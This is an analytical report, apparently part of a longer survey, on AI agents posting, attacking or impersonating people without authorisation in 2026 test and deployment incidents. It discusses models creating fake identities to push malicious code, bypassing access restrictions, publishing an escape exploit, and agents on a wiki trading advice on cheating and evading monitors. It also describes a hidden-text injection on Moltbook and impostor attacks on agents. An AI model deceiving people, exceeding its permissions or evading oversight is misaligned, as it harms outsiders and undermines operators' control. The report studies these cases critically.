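A sample of this size leaves a lot of uncertainty. Wilson's method, a standard way to put an interval around a proportion when the counts are small, gives these 95 per cent bounds, where *p* is the observed share, *n* the number of runs and *z* = 1.96:

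(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.082 and *n* = 122, this gives (0.0977 ± 0.0512)/1.0315, or about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. AISI also published the total number of runs for each of the two models involved, so the same interval can be calculated for each. GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for one of the ten offending runs, which leaves nine for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
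|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4 to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5 to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5 to 14.4% |

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on how often AISI ran each model. It would have been about 21 per cent with Mythos 5 alone, and 1 run in 79 without Mythos 5.

Even the intervals are too narrow, because Wilson's method assumes that the runs are independent. These runs were not, since later agents picked up accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub. The 19 actions are even more closely linked. AISI traces them mainly to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so it would be a mistake to count them as 19 separate decisions to deceive or attack somebody.

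These percentages don't measure how often such actions happen in ordinary use. AISI set one kind of task, breaking into a network. The task was very hard, some prompts were faulty, the filters were off, and a single run could last more than a day. Almost none of these conditions apply when someone asks an agent to answer a shop's customers. The count also covers everything outside the scope of the test, including files sent privately, so it doesn't measure the rate of unsanctioned publication under test conditions either. OpenAI's spokesperson told Scientific American that the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use", which is correct, although OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion.

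Such rates depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from its own training and testing for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found four incidents comprising seven runs, or roughly one run in 69 million. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access in a first-stage scan, which passed on only 9.2 million for closer review. This low rate is therefore as poor a guide to ordinary use as AISI's high one.

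### Whether the agent took the people for real

Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as "personas", as though AISI had created them for the exercise. If the model treated the maintainer as a character in a game, its false reviewer was a move in that game, like a bluff in poker. AISI's first report left open whether the model did treat the maintainer this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up, tested this by experiment.

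On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious pull request and rewrote it, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied all the responses, so nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm a real person.

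After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it simply carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The model had the information it needed to reach the right conclusion when asked, but it did not apply that conclusion to its own actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They call this motivated reasoning because all 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 cited a project file containing notes for an AI coding assistant in 90 per cent of its answers. It took the file as a sign that the testers had planted the project as bait, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent of its answers, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the surroundings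 were fake, although Anthropic had released the model in June of that year.

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a separate incident. Its testers had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open, and the prompt did not specify which systems were in scope. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed, and published three versions of a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the log without the surrounding context, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system.

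Anthropic first attributed its incidents to a sincere belief that the targets were simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, conceding that it should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. The same caution applies to all the private reasoning quoted from these logs. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their two main sources, the chain of thought and the answers to questions, both come from the model under investigation. The planned delay before the false endorsement is stronger evidence than the talk of personas, because the timing of the posts matches the plan. It shows that the model was managing how its messages would look to a reader, but not whether it believed that reader was a person.

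In the follow-up, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested whether other models behave this way. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting after several failed attempts, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent, Opus 5 in 1 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Some models created a fake identity, one of the earlier stages, without attempting the rest. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of its 200 runs but tried to influence a human reviewer in only 11.

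The newer Anthropic models' low scores may make them look better behaved than they are, because these models more often suspected that they were taking an alignment test and might behave differently if they did not. GPT-6 Astra's high score may be inflated, because in 89 per cent of its runs the model correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it may therefore have attacked more freely than it would on the real internet.

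### Conflicting instructions and missing ones

Unlike in the British case, the operator in another case had given a clear rule, but the model followed a different one. OpenAI had built a model to work alone for very long periods and tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions ask entrants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub. After an hour of trying, the model got past the restrictions on outside access and opened pull request 287 on the contest's public page.

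The operator's restriction, "only to Slack", had more authority than the contest's rules, which just explain how to enter. The model may have weighed the two and chosen wrongly, or it may have lost track of the restriction. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Either way, the model should have taken the barrier it spent an hour on as a sign that OpenAI did not want a public post.

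The post described a real improvement, a new schedule for reducing the size of the model's adjustments as training goes on. As far as OpenAI's account shows, it deceived nobody, and the contest welcomes entries. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly but could not take the post back, because other contestants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite it. One of them came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. Opus found the pull request and built on it.

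Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April, describes how an earlier internal version escaped its restricted test environment and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit (a working method of using a security flaw) online. The agent was announcing its own achievement, as in many posts where agents describe themselves, but the details could also help anyone who wanted to repeat the escape. A person who sets a containment test may well forbid damage without thinking to forbid publication of the method.

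Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip about a murder. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on 18 July Anthropic had the model make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved homicides, and the model filled in the form there to say it might have information about one of the killings. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it from Anthropic in October.

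The tip is a borderline case of publication, since it went into a site's records and not onto a public page. It is a much clearer case of impersonation, because such forms are for people who saw or heard something, and anyone reading the tip would have assumed that such a person had sent it. Yet the model had arguably done what it was told, since submitting a tip is an obvious example of a task for a page that asks for tips. The instruction to "perform them" is harmless on a page with a currency converter, but it made no exception for pages where submitting a form sends the authorities information about a dead person.

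*OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also took 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded and posted them on image-hosting sites, at addresses that were not publicly listed. The images came from accounts whose settings let OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI called the posting an inappropriate use of the data, but would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or when the agents had posted them. OpenAI removes account details before training and says it cannot link the images back to accounts, so it presumably cannot warn the people concerned.

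In this case, an agent posted users' pictures without permission from its operator or its developer. It used no false name, and the posts hardly count as messages. The users had allowed OpenAI to learn from their pictures, but no reasonable reading of that setting covers showing them to strangers, so OpenAI could not have authorised the posts under that permission.

### The German wiki and "OpenAIResearcher"

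The largest of the 2026 cases took place on DseWiki, a nearly dormant German-language wiki about programming. Some accounts confused it with the German Wikipedia, as TechSpot points out. Four independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective reconstructed about 18,000 posts from the wiki. Agents had posted them over six weeks under 3,700 self-chosen names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*.

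Most of the posts had a practical purpose. The agents were working on timed web research tasks, and they left each other answers. They also traded advice on cheating and avoiding human monitors, and discussed how to impersonate the site's moderators. OpenAI had intended the agents' restricted environment to stop them from posting to the internet, so the posts were unsanctioned. But the researchers worked from the agents' public messages and did not have their prompts, so they could not check whether the prompts told the agents not to post.

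*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May, and that a human moderator noticed and removed them on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits, roughly 70 per cent of the total. By 19 June they had noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they started making backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ". According to SiliconANGLE, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day.

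Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, including "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Whether such a name is impersonation depends on which part of it one considers. "OpenAI" was accurate, because the company confirmed that the agents came from there. "Researcher" normally means a human employee, so a volunteer clearing thousands of strange pages from the wiki could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's staff were responsible. But the agents were doing research tasks for OpenAI, so the word also described their role. "OAIResearchMar26" looks more like a label for a batch of work than a person's name.

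A useful criterion is whether a message would still have served its purpose if every reader had known who sent it. The second GitHub account in the British test would have been useless, because an author's endorsement of his own code carries no weight. On DseWiki the readers that mattered were other agents, and an answer to a timed question was equally useful to them whoever had signed it. A name that mentioned OpenAI may also have helped them recognise one another. By this criterion, "OpenAIResearcher" is self-description that happened to mislead people. Posing as a moderator would have failed the criterion, since readers follow a moderator's instructions only because a moderator gives them.

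The name "OpenAIResearcher" was still a problem because it linked OpenAI to posts about cheating that the company had not approved, just as the shop's agent linked the shop to a boast. The moderator also could not have known from the name alone where the posts came from, because anyone can register under it, including somebody who wants to embarrass OpenAI. The name became good evidence only together with the visits from OpenAI's network and the company's confirmation.

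The 3,700 names, which average about five posts each, are also an unreliable count of agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. DseWiki was not the only site the agents used. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found further sites within days, and Cormac Slade Byrd, one of the original researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the agents had "tried a variety of venues".

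### Persistence at a task

Several of these posts exist only because an agent persisted. OpenAI's earlier models also tried the NanoGPT contest with the same conflicting instructions, but they failed to get past the restrictions, abandoned the idea of a pull request, and published nothing. When a moderator deleted the agents' pages on DseWiki, the agents made copies. During the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face that same summer, OpenAI's agents used an internal company system as a message board. After the company deleted the board, the agents re-created it by another method, OpenAI researchers said in a talk reported by Scientific American.

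Anthropic defines persistence as Claude working around a restriction "instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given. It puts most of the misbehaviour in its October report under this heading, including a case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The false murder tip fits the definition less well, because the reported facts include no obstacle to the model's task. Mythos Preview's write-up of its exploit also fits less well, because the exploit had already worked, unless the model treated public proof of success as part of the task.

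OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* has a section headed "Persistence is valuable, but can amplify misalignment". "Amplify" seems accurate, because an agent that keeps trying for an hour, or for 34 hours, is much more likely to discover what its operator forgot to forbid than one that stops at the first obstacle. Developers cannot simply train persistence away, because models need it to finish the long and difficult work that customers want from them.

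The origin of the harmful form is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supported it. They call their evidence indirect because they had no access to the training process. Anthropic, which did have access, found no definitive root cause. It identified some biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation.

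Practical obstacles can also make a model look better behaved than it is. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not attack in the simulated challenges, the main reason in their chains of thought was a practical barrier, such as being unable to get an email address or open a GitHub account. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 may therefore have a perfect record more because it had trouble creating accounts than because it was reluctant to deceive, and a more capable model with the same inclinations could behave worse.

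Better instructions greatly reduce the problems caused by gaps but do not eliminate them. Adding 16 facts about the situation to Mythos 5's summary never stopped it from attacking. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 30). An instruction in the system prompt, where operators usually put their rules, might work better than one in a summary, but the experiment did not test that.

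## Measurements of many AI accounts at once

Researchers who study a public forum can collect hundreds of thousands of messages from tens of thousands of accounts, but unlike a laboratory testing its own agents, they cannot see what the agents were told to do. OpenAI confirmed that the agents on the German wiki were its own. On Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, the accounts belong to thousands of different people, and no single company can confirm whose they are.

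### Moltbook and the news about it

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes on themed boards called submolts. Agents post through a programming interface, and people are only supposed to watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days, and that by 31 January they were publishing nearly 43,000 posts a day. Some accounts discussed whether they were conscious and founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Others announced a secret language or published manifestos against humanity, including a call for a "total purge" of humans.

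Screenshots spread quickly. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", and a cryptocurrency linked to it rose by 1,800 per cent. People have written about conscious machines and the end of humanity for a century, and a model trained on their work can produce more of it on request. These posts became world news because it seemed to readers that machines had come up with the ideas among themselves, without being asked.

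There was little evidence for this belief. Li reports that the security company Wiz found Moltbook's database open to anyone and learned from it that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let a person post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site. A person could easily pass for a machine on Moltbook, the reverse of the usual kind of impersonation. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) also noted in *Let There Be Claws* that checks on who ran an account were weak or absent.

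Li collected every post from the first fourteen days and some of the comments, and found about 56,000 accounts that had posted or commented. Most of the 1.5 million registered agents had apparently never written anything in public, so that figure is a poor guide to how many were publishing.

### Telling a timer from a person

Li's dataset contains 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments. To separate agents acting on their own from agents that people were prompting, Li used the timer in OpenClaw, the program that ran most of them. In its instruction file, Moltbook told agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours. An agent following its timer should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person can prompt an agent to post at any time.

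Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.07 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.02. A second account leaves gaps of 0.2, 9.0, 1.0 and 5.8 hours. The mean is again 4.0 hours, but the standard deviation is about 3.6 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.90.

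Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts that Li required. They divided as follows:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

Li treated the first two groups, 15.3 per cent of the total, as autonomous and the last two, 54.8 per cent, as influenced by people. Li then searched for the first post on each of six viral themes. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts, and the first anti-human post came from a mixed one. Li could not classify the accounts behind the other two first posts by timing. Li concluded that people had overwhelmingly driven the viral stories.

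### How the method can err

Li had no independent record of which accounts ran on a timer, so could not test the labels against known cases. The labels can also depend on how the standard deviation is calculated. For the second account above, dividing by three instead of four, as statisticians usually do with a sample, raises the coefficient from 0.90 to 1.04 and changes the label from mixed to irregular. Li's stated formula is consistent with either divisor.

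A bigger problem is that an agent decides each time it wakes whether to post. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours, posts with probability *p*, and never hears from a person. The gaps between its posts are then multiples of four hours, and their coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). If it posts half the time, the coefficient is 0.71, which Li labels mixed. To count as autonomous, the agent would have to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes.

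This simple model never gives a coefficient above 1, so it cannot account for the irregular groups. But the site's shutdown could have put some agents in them. After the breach, Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours, and every agent needed new credentials before it could return. (The paper's methods section dates the start to 31 January, which would make the shutdown 68 hours long; its introduction says 1 February, which fits the 44-hour figure.) An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with twenty such gaps on record, has a coefficient of zero. One additional gap of 44 hours raises the coefficient to 1.44, so the agent would count as influenced by a person even though only the shutdown interrupted its schedule. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but describes no step for removing the shutdown gap. The error can affect only accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown,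 and many accounts joined later, so it doesn't explain all of the 54.8 per cent.

The shutdown weakens Li's main check on the method. Of the accounts that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7 per cent were irregular, which Li took as confirmation that people had brought their agents back first. But any account returning from before the shutdown had a very long gap in its record, and would have tended to look irregular however it was run. Elsewhere the paper reports the opposite order, with agents on timers resuming before people did. Li had also expected promotional language and the owners' Twitter profiles to correlate with the timing labels, but neither did. Li interpreted this as evidence that each signal measures something different, though it could equally mean that one or more of them does not measure human influence.

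Li's finding that no viral theme began with a clearly autonomous agent is weaker still. Li identified themes by keywords, and those for anti-human posts included "humans are", so a remark that humans are asleep at night would match. Only four of the six first posters had a timing label. Because 84.7 per cent of classified accounts were outside the autonomous group, four picked at random would include no autonomous account about 51 per cent of the time (0.847⁴).

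The first account to post the anti-human manifestos had a coefficient of 0.881, almost the same as the second account in the worked example. Li nevertheless attributed the manifestos to people, because their share of posts fell from 0.43 per cent before the breach to 0.06 per cent after the restart, as one would expect if they depended on continued human effort. But posts about "my human" also fell, from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent, and Li attributed those to the platform. The manifestos could also have declined because interest in a joke faded, even if nobody's access was cut off.

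People were probably behind much of what made the news. The open database and Stewart's work on the screenshots are better evidence for this than Li's paper. Li wrote it in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

As with MJ Rathbun's timestamps, even perfect timing labels would not show who authorised a post. A person may tell an agent to "post something" and leave the subject to the model, which produces an irregularly timed post whose content the operator never considered. Moltbook's own instruction file suggested that agents "start a discussion about AI/agent life" and share something they had helped their human with, so an agent that posted about its own existence may have been following the website's prompt. Posts that matched these suggestions made up only 2.5 per cent of the total but received an average of 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for other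 posts.

### How much of it was harmful

In *When Agents Talk*, the security firm 10a Labs (2026) asked a different question about nearly the same material. It collected 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts over seventeen days and used a language model to sort them. The model first decided whether each post was benign, then put each remaining post into one of three categories, choosing the most serious if several applied.

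| Category | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hostility to a group | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | False authority, fear, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of passwords or keys, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Not benign, no category given | | 513 | 0.22% |
| All harmful | | 41,793 | 18.28% |

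Specialists checked about 400 posts by hand and disagreed with the model most often about the manipulative category, which 10a Labs warns may be too broad. That category accounts for about 70 per cent of the harmful posts. It covers anti-human rhetoric, false urgency and demands for obedience, so a theatrical manifesto that nobody took seriously could count alongside a real attempt to pressure readers. The toxic and malicious categories together come to only 5.2 per cent. The malicious figure is the most reliable, because a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts the model had flagged. One flagged post offered agents free access to an Anthropic model through an unknown server, whose operator could have read everything the agents sent.

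A few accounts can also produce many of the harmful posts, so the percentage of posts that are harmful does not show what percentage of agents posted them. On 31 January two accounts, Hackerclaw and thehackerman, published 5,295 copies of a slogan ending "No more humans", 4,999 of them within a single minute. They also posted 1,884 friendly greetings containing hidden text, made to look like system instructions, with directions for any agent reading it to give upvotes and follow accounts. 10a Labs suspects that one operator ran both accounts. If the classifier flagged all 7,179 posts, the two accounts produced about a sixth of the site's harmful posts, and without them the harmful share would drop to 15.6 per cent.

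The firm's results agree with Li's that a few accounts can dominate the site. Li found that four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments collected up to 5 February, nearly all on that day. When two of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically twelve seconds apart. Both studies also found that anti-human material was rare among the posts that drew attention or matched the theme. 10a Labs grouped 4,943 posts with more than fifty comments by subject. The group on human extinction and AI control contained 20 posts, or 0.4 per cent, while the largest, on how agents can keep memories between sessions, contained 294. The two datasets cover mostly the same posts, so the studies do not independently confirm each other.

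10a Labs stresses the operator's files and describes agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors. It argues that who typed a given post doesn't matter, since an instruction to install malware is dangerous whether a person or a model wrote it. This is right for security, but less helpful for deciding whether anyone approved a message. Its claim that the human creator determines what an agent believes and discusses is also too strong. The operator of MJ Rathbun claimed to have given that agent very little direction, and could not say how some lines had got into its personality file.

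### The site after its first weeks

Moltbook remained active well after 6 February, the date by which Li described it as having largely wound down. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) counts 3,251,763 posts and 17,746,686 comments between the site's opening and 31 July. Subtracting Li's totals leaves roughly 17,700 posts a day from 11 February onwards, slightly more than the 16,200 a day of the first two weeks. Comments fell from about 17 per post to fewer than five. The comparison is rough because the studies collected their data separately and the early comment total includes the floods.

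Accounts seldom answered one another at either stage. In Li's data, when one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human networks. The later study also found mostly one-way exchanges, similar to broadcasting. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, had asked early on whether posting there was social or an "as-if performance", and concluded that it was either a thin imitation of human conversation or something very different from it. According to Li, 91 per cent of the material on the viral themes consisted of new posts and only 9 per cent of replies. This matters for the news stories because "agents founded a religion" suggests that the agents discussed the religion and came to share it.

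The later study treats each account as an agent and does not try to separate activity prompted by people from activity triggered by timers. Six months of data have therefore made it much clearer how accounts on Moltbook behave, but not how many of them acted on their own. Finding that out would require technical identification that reliably links each account to its agent and operator.

### Campaigns that people directed

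Human direction is much easier to establish in two influence campaigns from 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes one from Iran, which the company named Bogus Bylines, and one from Russia, which it named Dark Clark. OpenAI could read what the operators had typed into ChatGPT, but it did not identify who was ultimately behind either campaign.

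The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, presented as Americans or other Westerners, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the articles were about the conflict between the United States and Iran. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, the operators routinely gave ChatGPT an English draft and a publication's submission rules, and asked for suggested edits. After approving the changes, they asked for an email pitching the article to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a biography for one of the journalists.

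The Port St. Joe Star, a local American newspaper, published one of the articles without checking who the writer was because it came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Posts under another invented author's name appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where staff do not review posts before publication. The section's rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but the posts were still up when the report came out.

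The Russian campaign relied less on AI text. Its operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. Local employees, who seem not to have known whom they worked for, interviewed experts and wrote reports. Much of what the centre published was these employees' own research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, but also used it for help with forged documents and scripts for fake recordings. By their own account, they impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A local outlet confirmed that one such event took place. A Polish news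 report on it led a Polish member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives separate ratings for the Iranian articles and the Iranian social media comments. For comparison, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes an operation that spread false claims about the company on X, and CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes a pro-Russian operation built around an organisation called IBI.

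| Operation | Main channel | Level |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about OpenAI | Posts on one platform | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, comments | Social media comments in English and Persian | 2 |
| IBI | An organisation's website and social media posts | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, articles | Established news and opinion sites | 4 |
| Dark Clark | A front organisation, forged material and real events | 5 |

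The Iranian comments and articles are the most useful comparison because the same people used the same tool for both. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the comments typically drew likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from the operation's own accounts. Six or seven articles appeared each month, far fewer than the 4,999 posts that Hackerclaw put on Moltbook in a minute, but they appeared under a publication's name. In these cases the channel seems to have mattered much more than the quantity. However, the scale measures how far material travels, not whether anybody believed it.

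Moltbook's manifestos and the Iranian Bogus Bylines articles both depended on a false claim about who had written them. The manifestos were presented as written without human involvement, and the articles as the work of independent Western journalists. A call to purge humanity is not very newsworthy if a person typed it to get attention, and few editors would knowingly run an article on the war from hired Iranian operators. But the Iranian operators chose the subject, approved the edits and wanted the deception, so theirs was a conventional influence campaign that used AI, in which no AI system published anything without its operator's permission.

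Experts and OpenAI differ somewhat on how much the AI contributed. OpenAI stressed that both operations resembled influence campaigns from before generative AI, and said the software made some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for the Iranians, because a few years ago such an operation would have struggled to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The two views are compatible, since planting articles under false names is an old method that used to need fluent writers.

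Some of the evidence of success comes from the operators' own reports and should be treated with caution. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for, and the Iranian operators used a misleading calculation to measure their effect on social media. Those reports also helped OpenAI catch the Russian operators. Operators who run an open model on their own computers leave no such record with any company, so OpenAI's cases cannot show how common these campaigns are.

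## Experiments on what agents will publish and whom they will claim to be

OpenAI could read what the Iranian operators typed into ChatGPT but could not control it. In an experiment, researchers can change one line of an agent's instructions and run the agent again to see what difference the line makes. Shapira and colleagues did little of this and instead gave twenty people two weeks to try whatever they liked.

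### Two weeks with six agents

Besides its email and Discord accounts, each of the six agents had its own virtual machine with permanent storage and no restrictions on its tools. Four of them, including Ash, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Ash posted on Discord and Moltbook about its first week of sending emails, and named six researchers who had not agreed to this. When one of them complained, Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected this and each later offer. Ash eventually deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files, agreed to leave the server, and stopped answering people who had no part in the dispute. Its owner then told it to stay, and it did. Ash had also claimed the record was gone, although the names were still in the conversation it was working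 from. The case shows that an agent can publish personal details without asking, and that a later complaint can push it into remedies far more drastic than the fault warranted.

Ash also lost track of who could read its messages. While handling the fictional password, it announced in a public Discord channel that it would reply "silently via email only".

A researcher posing as Ash's owner spread the false emergency about "Haman Harasha" in one conversation. Another researcher gained more lasting control by persuading Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in its memory. The constitution was on a web page that the researcher could edit, and the researcher later added "holidays" with their own rules. One holiday let agents send professional emails without permission. On another, Ash emailed the agent Flux to try to make it shut down. Through these rules,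 a stranger granted permissions that only the owner had the right to grant. Ash also shared the link with another agent unprompted.

Doug and Mira did better when a researcher emailed them claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both refused to cooperate. But they checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email described as stolen. If the warning had been true, the same check would have led them to trust the impostor.

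The study doesn't establish that Claude resists impostors better than Kimi, because the two attacks differed in channel, story and request as well as in model. The attack on Ash itself combined the owner's display name, a new private channel, an emergency and an order to spread the word. Nobody repeated it without the emergency, so it is unclear whether the emergency mattered. Shapira and colleagues also did not record every failed attempt, so the success rate can't be calculated.

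### Runs with and without the suspected cause

A control supplies the missing comparison. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents as 108 offline simulations. Nearly all had a matched control that was identical except for the feature that the report blamed, which they call the hazard. The effect of the hazard on a model is then

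τ = P(harm with the hazard) − P(harm without it)

Across five models, harm occurred in 18 to 33 per cent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of runs without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it, a difference (τ) of about 17.7 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues also report reproducing the harm in 89 per cent of the simulations. This figure includes cases that worked only with older or weaker models, or after the researchers had adjusted the simulation. In the main runs, the five main models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 simulations, or 53 per cent.

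Most of the incidents involve deleted data, leaked secrets or misdirected payments, so they provide little evidence about publishing. One simulation is more relevant because it copies the first step of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents turned an internal system into a message board. Seventy agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on separate tasks, and half could not finish because the key they needed had gone to another agent. One line in the configuration listed a shared message board, with no instruction to use it. Eleven of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there, the first about a minute after the start. When the line listed a read-only copy of some files instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

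If the line made no difference, all eleven posters would land in the same group about three times in 10,000. That calculation treats the agents as independent, although they could read one another's posts, but the contrast is still hard to explain without the line. In another run, the prompt forbade messages to other agents, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. This doesn't show that the ban increased posting, because that run also added a sentence about scoring.

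### Models in human jobs

An agent may pass for a person simply because its operator gave it a person's job. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested 16 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Diep told a model, for example, that it was a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, then asked it four questions in a fixed order, beginning with how it had acquired its expertise. Diep repeated this 50 times for each model in each role, which gave 19,200 answers. Another model judged whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that it came from an AI. Its verdicts matched Diep's on 168 of 177 answers.

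| Role in the instructions | Disclosed at the first question | Disclosed over all four |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 100% | 99.9% |
| None | 100% | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

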